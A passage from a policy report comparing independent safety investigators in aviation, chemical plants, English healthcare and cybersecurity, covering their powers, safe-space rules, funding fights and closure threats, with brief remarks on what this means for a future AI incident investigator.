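Congress ended that conflict in 1958 by giving the job of writing the rules to another agency. The NTSB, which took over the investigations in 1967, depended on the Department of Transportation for administrative support but was supposed to act independently of it.

Two accidents show how little the NTSB's independence could achieve alone. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure partly collapsed the cabin floor and damaged the control cables beneath it, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a safer locking mechanism and vents to protect the floor. The FAA instead let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, make changes voluntarily. In March 1974 a cargo door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. The crew lost control, and all 346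 people aboard died.

Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. Separation would not have saved the Turkish airliner, because the NTSB had already found the fault and recommended a fix. The Act also created a duty for the Transportation Secretary to answer every recommendation, which was more relevant to that failure, although the Secretary could still reject a recommendation.

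### Annex 13 and European law

Other countries had been copying Britain's regulations since the 1920s. Australia's *Air Navigation (Investigation of Accidents) Regulations* (1927) and Ireland's 1928 regulations have almost the same title as the British ones.

International flights raised the further question of which country should investigate, since an airplane might be built in one country, registered in another and crash in a third. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, made the country where an accident happened responsible for investigating it. In 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted detailed rules for investigations as Annex 13 to the convention.

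Under the current version, the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based, can each send an accredited representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and bring advisers, including engineers from the manufacturer. After the Jeju Air crash at Muan in 2024, for example, South Korea led the investigation, and the NTSB took part because Boeing had designed and built the airplane. The lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if it can.

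ICAO can audit a country that ignores Annex 13 but cannot fine it, and a country can file a notice that it will not follow a particular standard. ICAO waited until 2016, 65 years after the first edition of Annex 13, to adopt a standard requiring each country to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator.

The European Union acted earlier and with more legal force. A 1994 directive required member states to set up permanent investigating bodies independent of their aviation regulators, and a 2010 regulation made this directly binding. The regulation also gave anyone who receives a safety recommendation 90 days to say what they will do about it or why they will do nothing. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. The UK's *Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) refer to Annex 13 "as that Annex has effect from time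 to time", so the reference includes ICAO's later amendments.

### How an NTSB investigation runs

The NTSB has people on call around the clock. After a major crash it sends a team led by an investigator in charge, with specialists who each run a group on a subject such as engines, air traffic control or weather. One of the board's members may go along to speak to the press, and researchers in Washington prepare a page or two on similar accidents and earlier recommendations. The team takes control of the wreckage and sends the flight recorders to the board's laboratory. If a company refuses to hand over records, the board can subpoena them.

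Most investigations are much smaller than this. According to the NTSB's annual report, the board launched 166 aviation investigations and issued 1,357 aviation reports in 2025. Its members voted on seven of those reports, and staff completed the rest.

Each group writes a factual report that gives no opinion about the cause. The board puts these reports in a public docket, together with interview transcripts, photographs and test results, usually months before it announces a conclusion. Engineers, reporters and bereaved families can then check the board's conclusions against the evidence. In a big case the board may also hold a hearing. The hearing on the Washington collision lasted 33 hours over three days, and the docket had more than 19,000 pages.

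The board's own staff then analyze the evidence and draft the final report. The board members discuss the draft at a public meeting and vote on its findings, probable cause and recommendations. A member who disagrees can publish a dissent. The Alaska Airlines door panel investigation took 17 months from accident to report, and the Washington investigation took about a year.

The board can make recommendations before an investigation ends. If it thinks a similar accident could kill people soon, it issues an urgent recommendation, as it did 14 times in 2025. It grades each reply to a recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable, and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient has acted or the board has given up.

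### The party system

The FAA is by law a party to every NTSB aviation investigation. The board chooses the other parties, typically the airline, the airframe and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' or controllers' unions. Party members join the board's specialist groups, help examine the wreckage and check the factual reports for errors. They do not take part in the analysis, but they can submit proposed findings.

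The board refuses to admit lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents people claiming damages to its investigations. A manufacturer that may have to pay the families helps gather the evidence, but the families cannot send their own expert. According to Salon (1999), many considered the board's "glaring weakness" to be its use of potential defendants as key sources of information.

Jim Hall, the board's chairman at the time, was worried enough to commission a study from RAND, a research institute. RAND released a summary in December 1999 and the full study the next year. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), in *Safety in the Skies*, found that the risk of lawsuits could compromise what parties told investigators, especially in complex accidents where a design might be at fault and large sums were at stake. They recommended strengthening the party system instead of abolishing it, and bringing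 in engineers from universities and government laboratories who had no stake in the findings. They also wanted the board to give a broader account of causes than its traditional brief statement.

The NTSB has kept the system mainly because it needs the expertise. It had about 400 employees in 2001 and could not keep a specialist on every aircraft in service. The manufacturer's engineers know how a part is supposed to work and where to find its drawings and test records. A company that takes part also learns of a defect as soon as the investigators do, and can warn other airlines without waiting for the report.

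Defenders of the system add that each party has an interest in exposing the others' mistakes. This seems to have worked after a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing 132 people. Boeing argued that the evidence pointed to the pilots, while the pilots' union argued that the rudder had malfunctioned. In March 1999, the board concluded that a valve had probably jammed and moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command. The FAA later ordered a redesign. But the union had the money and knowledge to argue with Boeing for years. If only the manufacturer understands a part, no other party can contradict the manufacturer, so RAND's advice about outside engineers makes sense.

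The board has also used its power to discipline parties. It removed American Airlines from an investigation in 2011 because the airline had downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing it over. In June 2024 it punished Boeing for giving reporters unpublished information about the Alaska Airlines accident. Boeing remained a party, but it lost access to the information investigators were producing and the right to question witnesses at the hearing. The board could be strict because it could still subpoena whatever it needed from Boeing.

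### After the Washington collision

The response to the collision near Reagan National Airport shows what a board can achieve without the power to give orders. The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations five weeks after the crash, and it says the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Closing part of the helicopter route was easy, and after so many deaths nobody wanted to defend keeping it open.

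The board has had much more trouble getting a recommendation about cockpit equipment adopted. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. It has never required them to carry ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. The board had asked for such a rule before the collision, and afterward it simulated what the equipment would have done. The jet's crew would have heard a first warning 59 seconds before impact and a second at 35 seconds, according to an NTSB news release (2026). That would probably have been enough time to avoid the helicopter, although a simulation cannot show how the pilots would have reacted.

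In February 2026 the board wrote to House leaders that it could not support the ALERT Act, a bill they had introduced in response to the crash, because it left out many of the board's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. The board also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and the recommendations. Within a month the sponsors had rewritten the bill, and NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said the new version would address the recommendations.

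The FAA moved more slowly. In September 2026 the board judged 11 of the agency's 33 replies unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). The FAA had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and begun reviews in six more, but it had not said whether it would require ADS-B In.

The FAA may have reasons other than inertia for not requiring the equipment. A regulator normally has to weigh the cost of equipping every affected aircraft before it writes a rule, and the NTSB does not. Still, the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, had lost patience, and asked "how many more decades have to go by" before the board had to recommend the equipment again after another tragedy.

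## Chemical plants: a US board created in 1990 and repeatedly threatened with closure

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990 to investigate chemical accidents, and modeled it on the NTSB. The CSB has similar legal powers but much less money and political protection. It did not open until 1998, and President Donald Trump has proposed closing it six times.

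### Bhopal and an eight-year wait

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas and killed thousands of people living nearby. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. Eight months later a leak of a different chemical at Institute sent more than 100 people to the hospital. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plastics plant near Houston killed 23 workers, and the following July an explosion at another Houston-area plant killed 17.

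Two federal regulators could investigate such accidents: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. Both mainly looked for broken rules, and few federal rules then covered the risk of explosions at chemical plants. Congress had grown frustrated with their investigations, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress told both agencies to write such rules and created the CSB to find out why accidents happened.

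President George H. W. Bush's administration never set the board up. President Bill Clinton nominated members, but in 1995 his administration decided not to fund the board and had the EPA and OSHA investigate major accidents jointly instead. The two agencies took two and a half years to report on an explosion that killed five workers in Lodi, New Jersey, in April 1995. Unions, environmental groups and Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey kept pressing for an independent board, and in late 1997, 13 years after Bhopal, Congress gave it $4 million to start work.

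### What the board can do

The law requires the board to investigate accidental releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage. Its investigators can enter the site, inspect records and equipment, and take samples, and the board can subpoena witnesses and documents. It cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. The EPA and the Labor Department must answer its recommendations within 180 days, but companies do not have to answer. The law also bars the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages.

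The response to a 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery shows how the board's work differs from a regulator's. The regulator, OSHA, fined BP $21 million for breaking safety rules. The board criticized BP's cost-cutting and also criticized OSHA for rarely inspecting refineries thoroughly.

Few other countries have a similar board. In Britain, for example, the regulators themselves investigate chemical accidents. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a speaker quoted Trish Kerin, the Australian director of a chemical engineers' safety center, as saying that "the rest of the world is jealous of the CSB."

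### Deepwater Horizon

The board can demand evidence only about accidents that the law covers, and a company can dispute whether the law covers a particular accident. On April 20, 2010, gas escaped from a well that the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The gas exploded and killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked oil for months.

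The Coast Guard and the Interior Department jointly investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout, although the Interior Department also regulated offshore drilling. Two senior House Democrats asked the CSB to investigate too, because it had already investigated the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, refused to comply with the board's subpoenas, and its lawyers had a serious argument that the board lacked jurisdiction. The law covers releases into the air from a "stationary source", and the rig was a vessel that could move from well to well. The law also bars the board from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB has authority to investigate.

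The Justice Department took Transocean to court on the board's behalf. A district judge ruled for the board in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the decision two to one in September 2014. The majority reasoned that the rig was stationary while it was connected to the well and holding its position above it. They also held that the board was investigating the gas escape and explosion, which were distinct from the oil spill that followed.

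By then more than four years had passed. The board had published two volumes of its report that June, including a new finding that the drill pipe had buckled inside the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should have sealed the well. The last volumes, on management and regulation, came out in April 2016. A presidential commission and the joint investigation had both reported in 2011, when the board's advice would have had the most influence. A law creating an AI investigator would also have to define which systems and incidents it covers, and a developer with good lawyers could challenge the definition in the same way.

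### Other disputes over access

ExxonMobil resisted the board's investigation of a near miss. In February 2015 an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of equipment that landed close to a tank containing hydrofluoric acid, which can form a deadly cloud. The board wanted documents about the acid, but ExxonMobil withheld many of them, arguing that the risk was outside the board's investigation because no acid had escaped from that tank. An appeals court sided with the board in 2019, two years after the board had published its final report.

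Other government agencies can also obstruct the board's investigations. After a fertilizer store exploded in West, Texas, in April 2013 and killed 15 people, the federal agency that investigates arson and explosives took control of the site in case someone had committed a crime. The CSB's chairman complained to the Senate that this agency had kept his investigators out for weeks and had disturbed much of the evidence with heavy machinery. The board's powers of entry were of little use because the criminal investigators had arrived first.

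### Thirty years without a reporting rule

An investigator also has to find out that an accident has happened. The 1990 law required the board to write a rule making companies report accidental releases, but the board operated for 22 years without one. It had a small staff and relied on news reports and a federal hotline for spills. Congress's auditors recommended in 2008 that it write the rule. The board asked for public comments the next year but then stopped pursuing the rule.

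In December 2017 a group of environmental and community organizations sued the board for not issuing a rule on reporting chemical releases. A federal judge ruled in February 2019 that the board had delayed unreasonably and gave it 12 months to finish the rule. The rule requires the owner or operator to tell the board within eight hours about any release that kills someone, puts someone in the hospital or causes at least $1 million in property damage. The EPA enforces the rule because the board cannot punish anyone.

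The board still investigates only a few of these accidents. Catherine Sandoval, a board member until July 2025, said about eight incidents were reported each month, according to *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*, a Seattle Times article that Chemical Processing republished. In June 2026 the board had nine investigations open.

### Six proposals to close the board

Trump proposed ending the board's funding in all four budgets of his first term and again for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The 2026 plan included about $844,000 to close the board by September 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025). For 2027 the board had to request zero funding. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* attributes the proposal to the administration's plans to "streamline functions across government".

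The Trump administration argues that the board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA, much as the Clinton administration decided in 1995 that those two agencies could do the job. The Trump administration has also called the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's control of the executive branch (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). The constitutional objection has been weaker since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies, because if the president can dismiss the board's members, he can control it without abolishing it.

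The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association for the chemical companies that the board investigates, told Bloomberg Government that the board's reports were "a valuable resource" and that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to save the board. A council spokesman had earlier told Claims Journal (2020) that it wanted a full board with adequate funding. The reports let companies learn from a competitor's accident at little cost. The board cannot fine companies, and they might be less supportive of an investigator with stronger powers.

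Congress has rejected the proposal every time, though it has considered deep cuts. For fiscal 2026, the House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. They settled on $14 million, $400,000 less than the year before, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). This budget pays for fewer than 50 employees.

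### The Longview disaster

On May 26, 2026, a tank ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington. It released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic liquid that breaks down wood for papermaking. The liquid burst through walls and flooded the lower floors of nearby buildings, where workers were holding their morning meetings. Eleven people died. The CSB opened an investigation within a day, with only two of its five board seats filled and a House bill pending that would cut its budget by more than 40%.

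The board published an update in August. An inspection contractor had examined the tank in July 2025 and found its lower walls thinner than the minimum safe thickness, according to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). The contractor rated the tank "not fit for continued service unless corrected" and found the same problem in October and February, but the company did not repair the tank or take it out of use.

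A few hours before the rupture, workers shut down the vessel that the tank supplied, but white liquor kept flowing into the tank until it was nearly full. After the rupture, the company called its medical response team over the radio without explaining what had spilled. One team member thought the liquid was water, waded in to rescue a colleague, and suffered serious burns.

Washington's workplace safety regulator finished its investigation first. In November it cited the company for 75 violations and fined it $9.2 million, the largest such fine in the state's history, according to PaperAge's *L&I Publishes Damning Report After 6-Month Investigation of Nippon Dynawave Tank Rupture* (2026). Its investigators interviewed more than 70 witnesses and reviewed more than 40,000 documents. They too found that the company had known about the thin walls for months and kept using the tank.

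This gives the duplication argument some support, because two public bodies investigated the same tank and the one that can issue fines established the most damaging fact within six months. But the CSB can also ask whether the regulator's inspections should have caught the problem, and whether the rules allow a mill to keep running a tank that its contractor has condemned. It can send its recommendations to every mill with similar tanks. The CSB had not determined the cause of the rupture by its August update, so it is not yet clear how much its final report will add.

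The disaster also changed the budget debate. Eight days after the rupture, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, to restore the board's funding to $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) lists the same amount in the bill the committee sent to the full House.

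That bill has not become law. On September 1 the House passed a temporary measure to keep agencies open through December 11, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). The measure generally holds agencies at their 2026 funding levels. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the full-year bill on November 12.

### An investigator without members

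The administration could stop much of the board's work without persuading Congress to close it. The president nominates the board's five members, but it has not had all five since 2011, and in 2020 it had only one. Unfinished investigations built up, some dating from 2016, and the board did not clear the backlog until December 2023. The board also had internal problems, and its chairman resigned in 2015 after members of both parties in Congress accused him of mismanagement.

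The two remaining members are Steve Owens, the chairperson, and Sylvia Johnson, both nominated by President Joe Biden. When the board has fewer than three members, its rules count whoever is in office as a quorum, which is how one person could run it in 2020. *Safety+Health* nevertheless reports that having only two members leaves the board without a quorum.

Those rules cannot help if the board has no members. Owens's and Johnson's terms end in February 2027, and the law does not provide for them to stay until they are replaced. Investigations usually take six to 18 months, so the Longview report may well not be ready by then. Board members must approve investigation reports, according to EPA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office that audits the board. Unless the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, the CSB could have the money and staff to finish the Longview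 investigation but nobody to approve the report.

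## Healthcare in England: a protected investigator and its planned abolition

Medical errors in England harm far more people than chemical accidents do, but until 2017 no independent body had the job of investigating them. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which now does this work, has compulsory powers and a statutory safe space. In May 2026, less than three years after HSSIB opened, the government introduced a bill to abolish it and give its work to the healthcare regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC). Ministers dropped the plan in October.

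### Borrowing from transport

English hospitals used to investigate nearly all their own accidents. When a hospital failed badly enough, ministers ordered a public inquiry, as they did over the neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital in the late 2000s.

*Learning from failure*, a 2014 article by Carl Macrae and Charles Vincent in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, argued that neither hospital investigations nor public inquiries worked well. A hospital's own investigators often had little training and could do little about causes outside the hospital, such as the design of a device or a piece of national guidance. A public inquiry could look beyond the hospital, but each one started from scratch, took years and then disbanded. Macrae, who had studied airline safety investigators, and Vincent, a leading researcher on patient safety, proposed a permanent body of professional investigators,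 like those for air, rail and sea. It would be independent of both regulators and hospitals.

A House of Commons committee chaired by Bernard Jenkin took up the idea and reported in March 2015. It cited an estimate of 12,000 avoidable hospital deaths a year and recommended a national investigator that could offer witnesses a safe space. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, accepted the recommendation that summer.

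The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began work in April 2017, 69 years after the National Health Service opened. Its first head, Keith Conradi, had run Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Ministers expected it to investigate up to 30 serious incidents a year, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gov response to the Report of the JC HSSI Bill*. Hospitals were reporting more than 10,000 a year, so the branch had to choose incidents that pointed to a wider risk.

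The branch had two weaknesses. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that the branch belonged to NHS Improvement, which oversaw the hospitals. It also had no statutory powers, so it relied on people's cooperation and could offer them little legal protection in return.

Fixing this took six years. The government published a draft bill in 2017, which would also have let approved hospitals run safe-space investigations into their own accidents. A committee of MPs and peers, again chaired by Jenkin, objected to that part, and the government removed it. A second bill in 2019 did not progress (Longfield, Slingo and Weatherill, *Health and Care Bill 2021*, 2021). Parliament passed the Health and Care Act in 2022, and HSSIB replaced the branch on October 1, 2023.

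### What HSSIB does

HSSIB can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak to its investigators. It decides what to investigate, although the health secretary can direct it to investigate a particular incident, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill (Fourteenth sitting) Debate* (2021). By June 2026, health secretaries had used that power for only one set of investigations, into the care of mental health in-patients.

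A finding about mental health wards shows why an investigator might learn more than an inspector. National guidance tells staff not to use risk assessment tools to judge whether a patient will self-harm, but HSSIB found that everyone was using them. Its investigators asked why and heard that staff could not get past the first screen of the wards' computer systems without ticking a risk box, and that they feared a coroner would ask about the assessment if a patient died. TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026) records Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, giving this example to MPs. An inspector could have marked every ward down for ignoring the guidance, but the computer systems would still have required staff to tick the box.

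HSSIB has about 50 staff and a budget of about £6 million a year. It makes recommendations only to national organizations, and had made 39 by June 2026. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Benneyworth told MPs that one recommendation, about tears in the body's main artery, was saving 300 lives a year. HSSIB's annual report says only that over 300 more patients a year are getting access to life-saving treatment. Some of those patients will die anyway, and others might have survived without the change.

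### How the safe space works

The 2022 Act protects any information, document or object that HSSIB holds for its investigations, if it relates to a safety incident and is not already lawfully public. This includes a nurse's interview, the investigators' notes and any equipment they have taken away. HSSIB and the people who work for it may not pass this material to anyone else, including the nurse's employer, the CQC, the police, a court or the patient's family. Unlawful disclosure is a criminal offence. The Act also makes HSSIB's reports generally inadmissible in proceedings about liability, employment and professional discipline.

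The protection covers only what HSSIB holds. The hospital still has the patient's medical records, and a family or a court can obtain them in the usual way. The police can also interview the same nurse. HSSIB can require the nurse to answer questions, but not questions whose answers might incriminate her. It also cannot make a hospital hand over legally privileged communications with its lawyers.

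HSSIB may, however, disclose protected material if its chief investigator reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public. It may also disclose material needed to prosecute offences against the investigation itself, such as giving investigators false information. Benneyworth described these exceptions to MPs more broadly, saying they allowed her to release information about criminal liability or a significant regulatory breach. She said HSSIB discussed such cases "not infrequently" but set a very high bar.

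Anyone else who wants the material has to apply to the High Court. The court may order disclosure only if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh the risks that disclosure would deter people from giving information to current or future investigations and would set back efforts to make healthcare safer.

The first harm arises in almost every case, because any disclosure might frighten a future witness. An applicant therefore needs a strong reason. But a judge would decide after the witness had spoken, so an investigator cannot honestly promise that nobody else will ever learn what the witness said.

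### What families and coroners stood to lose

Many bereaved families had already dealt with hospitals that hid information from them, and the proposal seemed to make some of that secrecy legal. Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for injured patients, argued that families should be able to learn whatever an investigator found out about their case. Since 2014, hospitals have had a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients or families about serious harm. Under the safe space, a surgeon could admit to HSSIB that he had been too tired to operate, and the family might never hear of it.

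A narrower objection was made on behalf of coroners, who have to establish how someone died and can warn public bodies about risks to other people. HSSIB might hold the best evidence for both tasks. The government's 2021 bill would have let coroners demand protected material directly, but peers feared that witnesses would then stop talking to investigators. Under the Act as passed, a coroner has to apply to the High Court for it, like anyone else.

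Supporters of the safe space reply that it takes nothing away from families or coroners, who can still get the records and question the witnesses. HSSIB also publishes a report that would not otherwise exist. Without the safe space, they argue, the surgeon would not have made his admission at all. Patients may need the protection too. Some told HSSIB they worried that their continuing treatment would be affected if the hospital knew they had talked.

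The best evidence that staff hold back from regulators is what they tell HSSIB's investigators. Benneyworth summarized it as "We tell you this, but we wouldn't tell a regulatory body". HSSIB stands to gain from reporting such remarks, but they are plausible because, by HSSIB's account, people in the health service still lose their jobs for raising concerns.

The families' objection would be weaker if hospitals obeyed the duty of candour. Hunt, who introduced the duty, told the Health and Social Care Committee that hospital lawyers advise their clients every day to say nothing because there may be a court case. If he is right, a hospital can withhold information from a family on its lawyers' advice, and the investigator can then withhold what it learns too. The investigator's secrecy is easier to defend because HSSIB uses what it hears to protect other patients, but that may not comfort the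 family much.

The safe space fits maternity investigations badly. From 2018 the old branch also investigated individual cases in which babies had died or suffered brain injuries during birth, and those parents expected a full account. In 2023 this program moved to the CQC rather than to HSSIB. Jenkin has said that the safe space was the obstacle, according to another MP's account in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026). Withholding a witness's words is easier to justify in a study of a national risk than in a report written to tell parents why their child died.

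### The government's case for abolition

In July 2025 Penny Dash, a doctor who chairs NHS England, published a review of patient safety that ministers had commissioned. She counted more than 150 organizations working on patient safety and thought their overlapping reviews and requests were distracting clinicians. She recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC. The government agreed and included the change in its Health Bill, introduced on May 14, 2026.

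Ministers argued that HSSIB was isolated, and that people would take more notice of its findings if they came from part of the regulator, the CQC. They also argued that the CQC would learn from the investigators' methods. DHSC's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) said that investigations were producing many recommendations "without resulting in tangible improvements".

That last complaint was fair about the health service as a whole. Dash had found about 430 recommendations on maternity care alone in five years. But very few recommendations came from HSSIB, and it sent none to individual hospitals, so abolishing it would have done little to reduce clinicians' workload. HSSIB had itself complained in a report about the number of recommendations that nobody acted on.

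Hunt agreed that weak follow-up was the main problem but opposed the merger. He told MPs that if air accident investigators called for a different screw in an engine, airlines all over the world would fit it instantly. This overstates how readily aviation acts on recommendations, as the FAA's response to the Washington collision shows. But the comparison suggests that a duty to act on accepted recommendations, with deadlines, would have been a more direct remedy than moving the investigators to another organisation.

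Dash also questioned the comparison with aviation, arguing that air accident investigators tend to look for a specific technical failure, such as a faulty component, while healthcare raises broader questions about the quality of care. Some air accidents were caused by a failed cargo door or missing bolts. But the Washington investigation was mostly about route design, staffing and ignored warnings, which are much closer to the problems HSSIB finds in hospitals.

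The bill came with safeguards. The investigators would have worked as a separate unit with the same powers, the same no-blame purpose and the same evidence bar. CQC staff outside the unit would generally have had no right to see protected material. The CQC had admitted serious failings, and ministers promised to delay the transfer until they were satisfied that it had improved. But according to DHSC's equality assessment, they planned to settle the unit's governance outside the legislation, which would have made it easier for a later government or CQC board to change.

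The unit would also have had less freedom to choose its work. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Caroline Johnson, pointed out that, according to the government's impact assessment, the health secretary would direct the "vast majority" of investigations. A minister who chooses the topics can avoid embarrassing ones without having to block an investigation.

### What HSSIB asked for

HSSIB (2026) said publicly that it was preparing for the move. When MPs questioned Benneyworth in June, she asked for substantial changes to the bill.

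She wanted the investigators to remain free to choose their subjects and make recommendations to any organization, including the CQC. She doubted that they could criticize the CQC effectively as one of its directorates. This was a practical concern, because the CQC sometimes misses problems. The Liberal Democrat MP Helen Morgan told the bill committee that it had given the hospital trust in Shrewsbury and Telford a good rating during serious failures in the trust's maternity care.

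Benneyworth also wanted the CQC to have a legal duty to protect the safe space. The draft allowed "connected individuals" to see protected material, and she thought this could cover anyone who worked at the CQC. Finally, she asked for the investigator to have its own leadership and identity within the CQC, as Healthwatch England, a patients' body, already did. She said that even an email from a CQC address would change how a witness responded.

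Macrae told the Health and Social Care Committee that he doubted any wording could solve the problem.

### The regulator's own warning

The CQC stood to gain staff and powers from the bill but told MPs that it might not be workable. In written evidence quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, the CQC said it had yet to find a solution that could "completely resolve this conflict".

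Suppose a midwife tells a safety investigator at the CQC about a dangerous practice that breaks the regulations. The CQC's inspectors are considering enforcement against the same maternity unit and ask to read her interview. The investigators have to refuse. The inspectors could then apply to the High Court, and Hunt thought they might be legally obliged to. One part of the CQC would be taking another to court, with the same board responsible for both.

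Even before anyone went to court, the board would be accountable for investigators whose protected evidence it could not see. The CQC might hold information about a danger to patients without its inspectors knowing about it or being able to act on it. If patients were then hurt, the public would reasonably ask why the regulator had done nothing.

The CQC can already apply to the High Court for HSSIB's evidence, although Benneyworth said nobody had yet taken legal action of this kind. This conflict between regulator and investigator is manageable because they are separate bodies, and the merger would have ended that separation without removing the conflict. The CQC would have held the confidential interviews itself, and the bill also gave it up to five years, instead of three, to prosecute hospitals and other providers for unsafe care.

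A government that housed an AI investigator inside an AI regulator, to save money and share scarce experts, would have to answer the same objection. The CQC had a strong interest in finding an answer but had not found one.

### The government drops the plan

The clause abolishing HSSIB was still in the bill when it went to the House of Lords from the House of Commons, where its final stages were scheduled for September 7 and 8. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that the government gave up the plan in the week of October 22. The department revised its fact sheet on October 22 to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current legal status. A few days later the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, also dropped the bill's plan to abolish Healthwatch England.

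At the end of October, the rest of the Health Bill was still going through the Lords. Meanwhile, HSSIB keeps its independence, powers and safe space under the 2022 Act.

Having its own statute probably helped HSSIB survive. Ministers had created the old branch by direction and could have closed it in much the same way. To abolish HSSIB they needed an Act of Parliament, which gave the CQC, former ministers and patient safety groups five months to object in public. A statute gives less protection against neglect than against sudden closure, as the CSB's empty seats show.

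### The American alternative

The United States has no equivalent of HSSIB. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2022 and 2024 to create a National Patient Safety Board, based partly on the NTSB, but none has passed.

The US Congress chose a different approach in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can voluntarily send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organization, a private or public body listed by the federal government. The organization analyzes reports from many hospitals and advises them on how to avoid similar errors. Federal law makes the reports confidential and generally keeps them out of lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings, though the patient's original medical records stay available.

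The 2005 Act therefore protects information much as HSSIB's safe space does, but it gives no investigator the power to demand that information. A patient safety organization cannot enter a hospital that declines to take part, and it does not normally publish accounts of individual deaths. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, worked with one of these organizations.

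## Computer security: a US board without subpoena power and a Dutch board with a general mandate

In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The US government responded by funding a team to help people stop such attacks, but it did not assign anyone to investigate why they succeeded. Security experts soon began asking for a body like the NTSB, and President Joe Biden ordered one, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), in May 2021. It completed three reviews before the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The Netherlands did not need a new body because its existing accident investigator could already investigate almost anything.

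### A part-time board inside a department

Biden's order followed the discovery in December 2020 that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a software update from SolarWinds, an American company, and used it to break into several federal agencies. The order told the CSRB to review that attack first, but the government instead asked the board to start with a newer problem, a flaw in software called Log4j, and the board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack. Trey Herr, a researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, told senators that a SolarWinds review might have embarrassed the government, or might have been impractical for a board that could not demand evidence, though he said both explanations were speculative (Herr (2024), in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*).

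The board began work in February 2022 with members from federal agencies and the security industry, all of whom kept their regular jobs. According to SC Media, the first group included the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity and an executive from the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The board belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and could not choose its own cases. The order required a review after the most serious incidents. Any other review needed a decision by the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian networks. Finished reports went to the secretary through CISA's director.

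The board also had no compulsory powers. Biden's order told it to protect confidential information but created no safe space or evidence bar, so a company that volunteered an embarrassing document took a legal risk. In April 2023 the board's leaders publicly backed a bill to establish it in law and give it subpoena power (Friedman, 2023, *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps and a request*). Under the proposal, the board could subpoena only information it could not get voluntarily, and only its federal members could vote to do so (CISA, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). Congress did not pass the bill.

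### Log4j and Lapsus$

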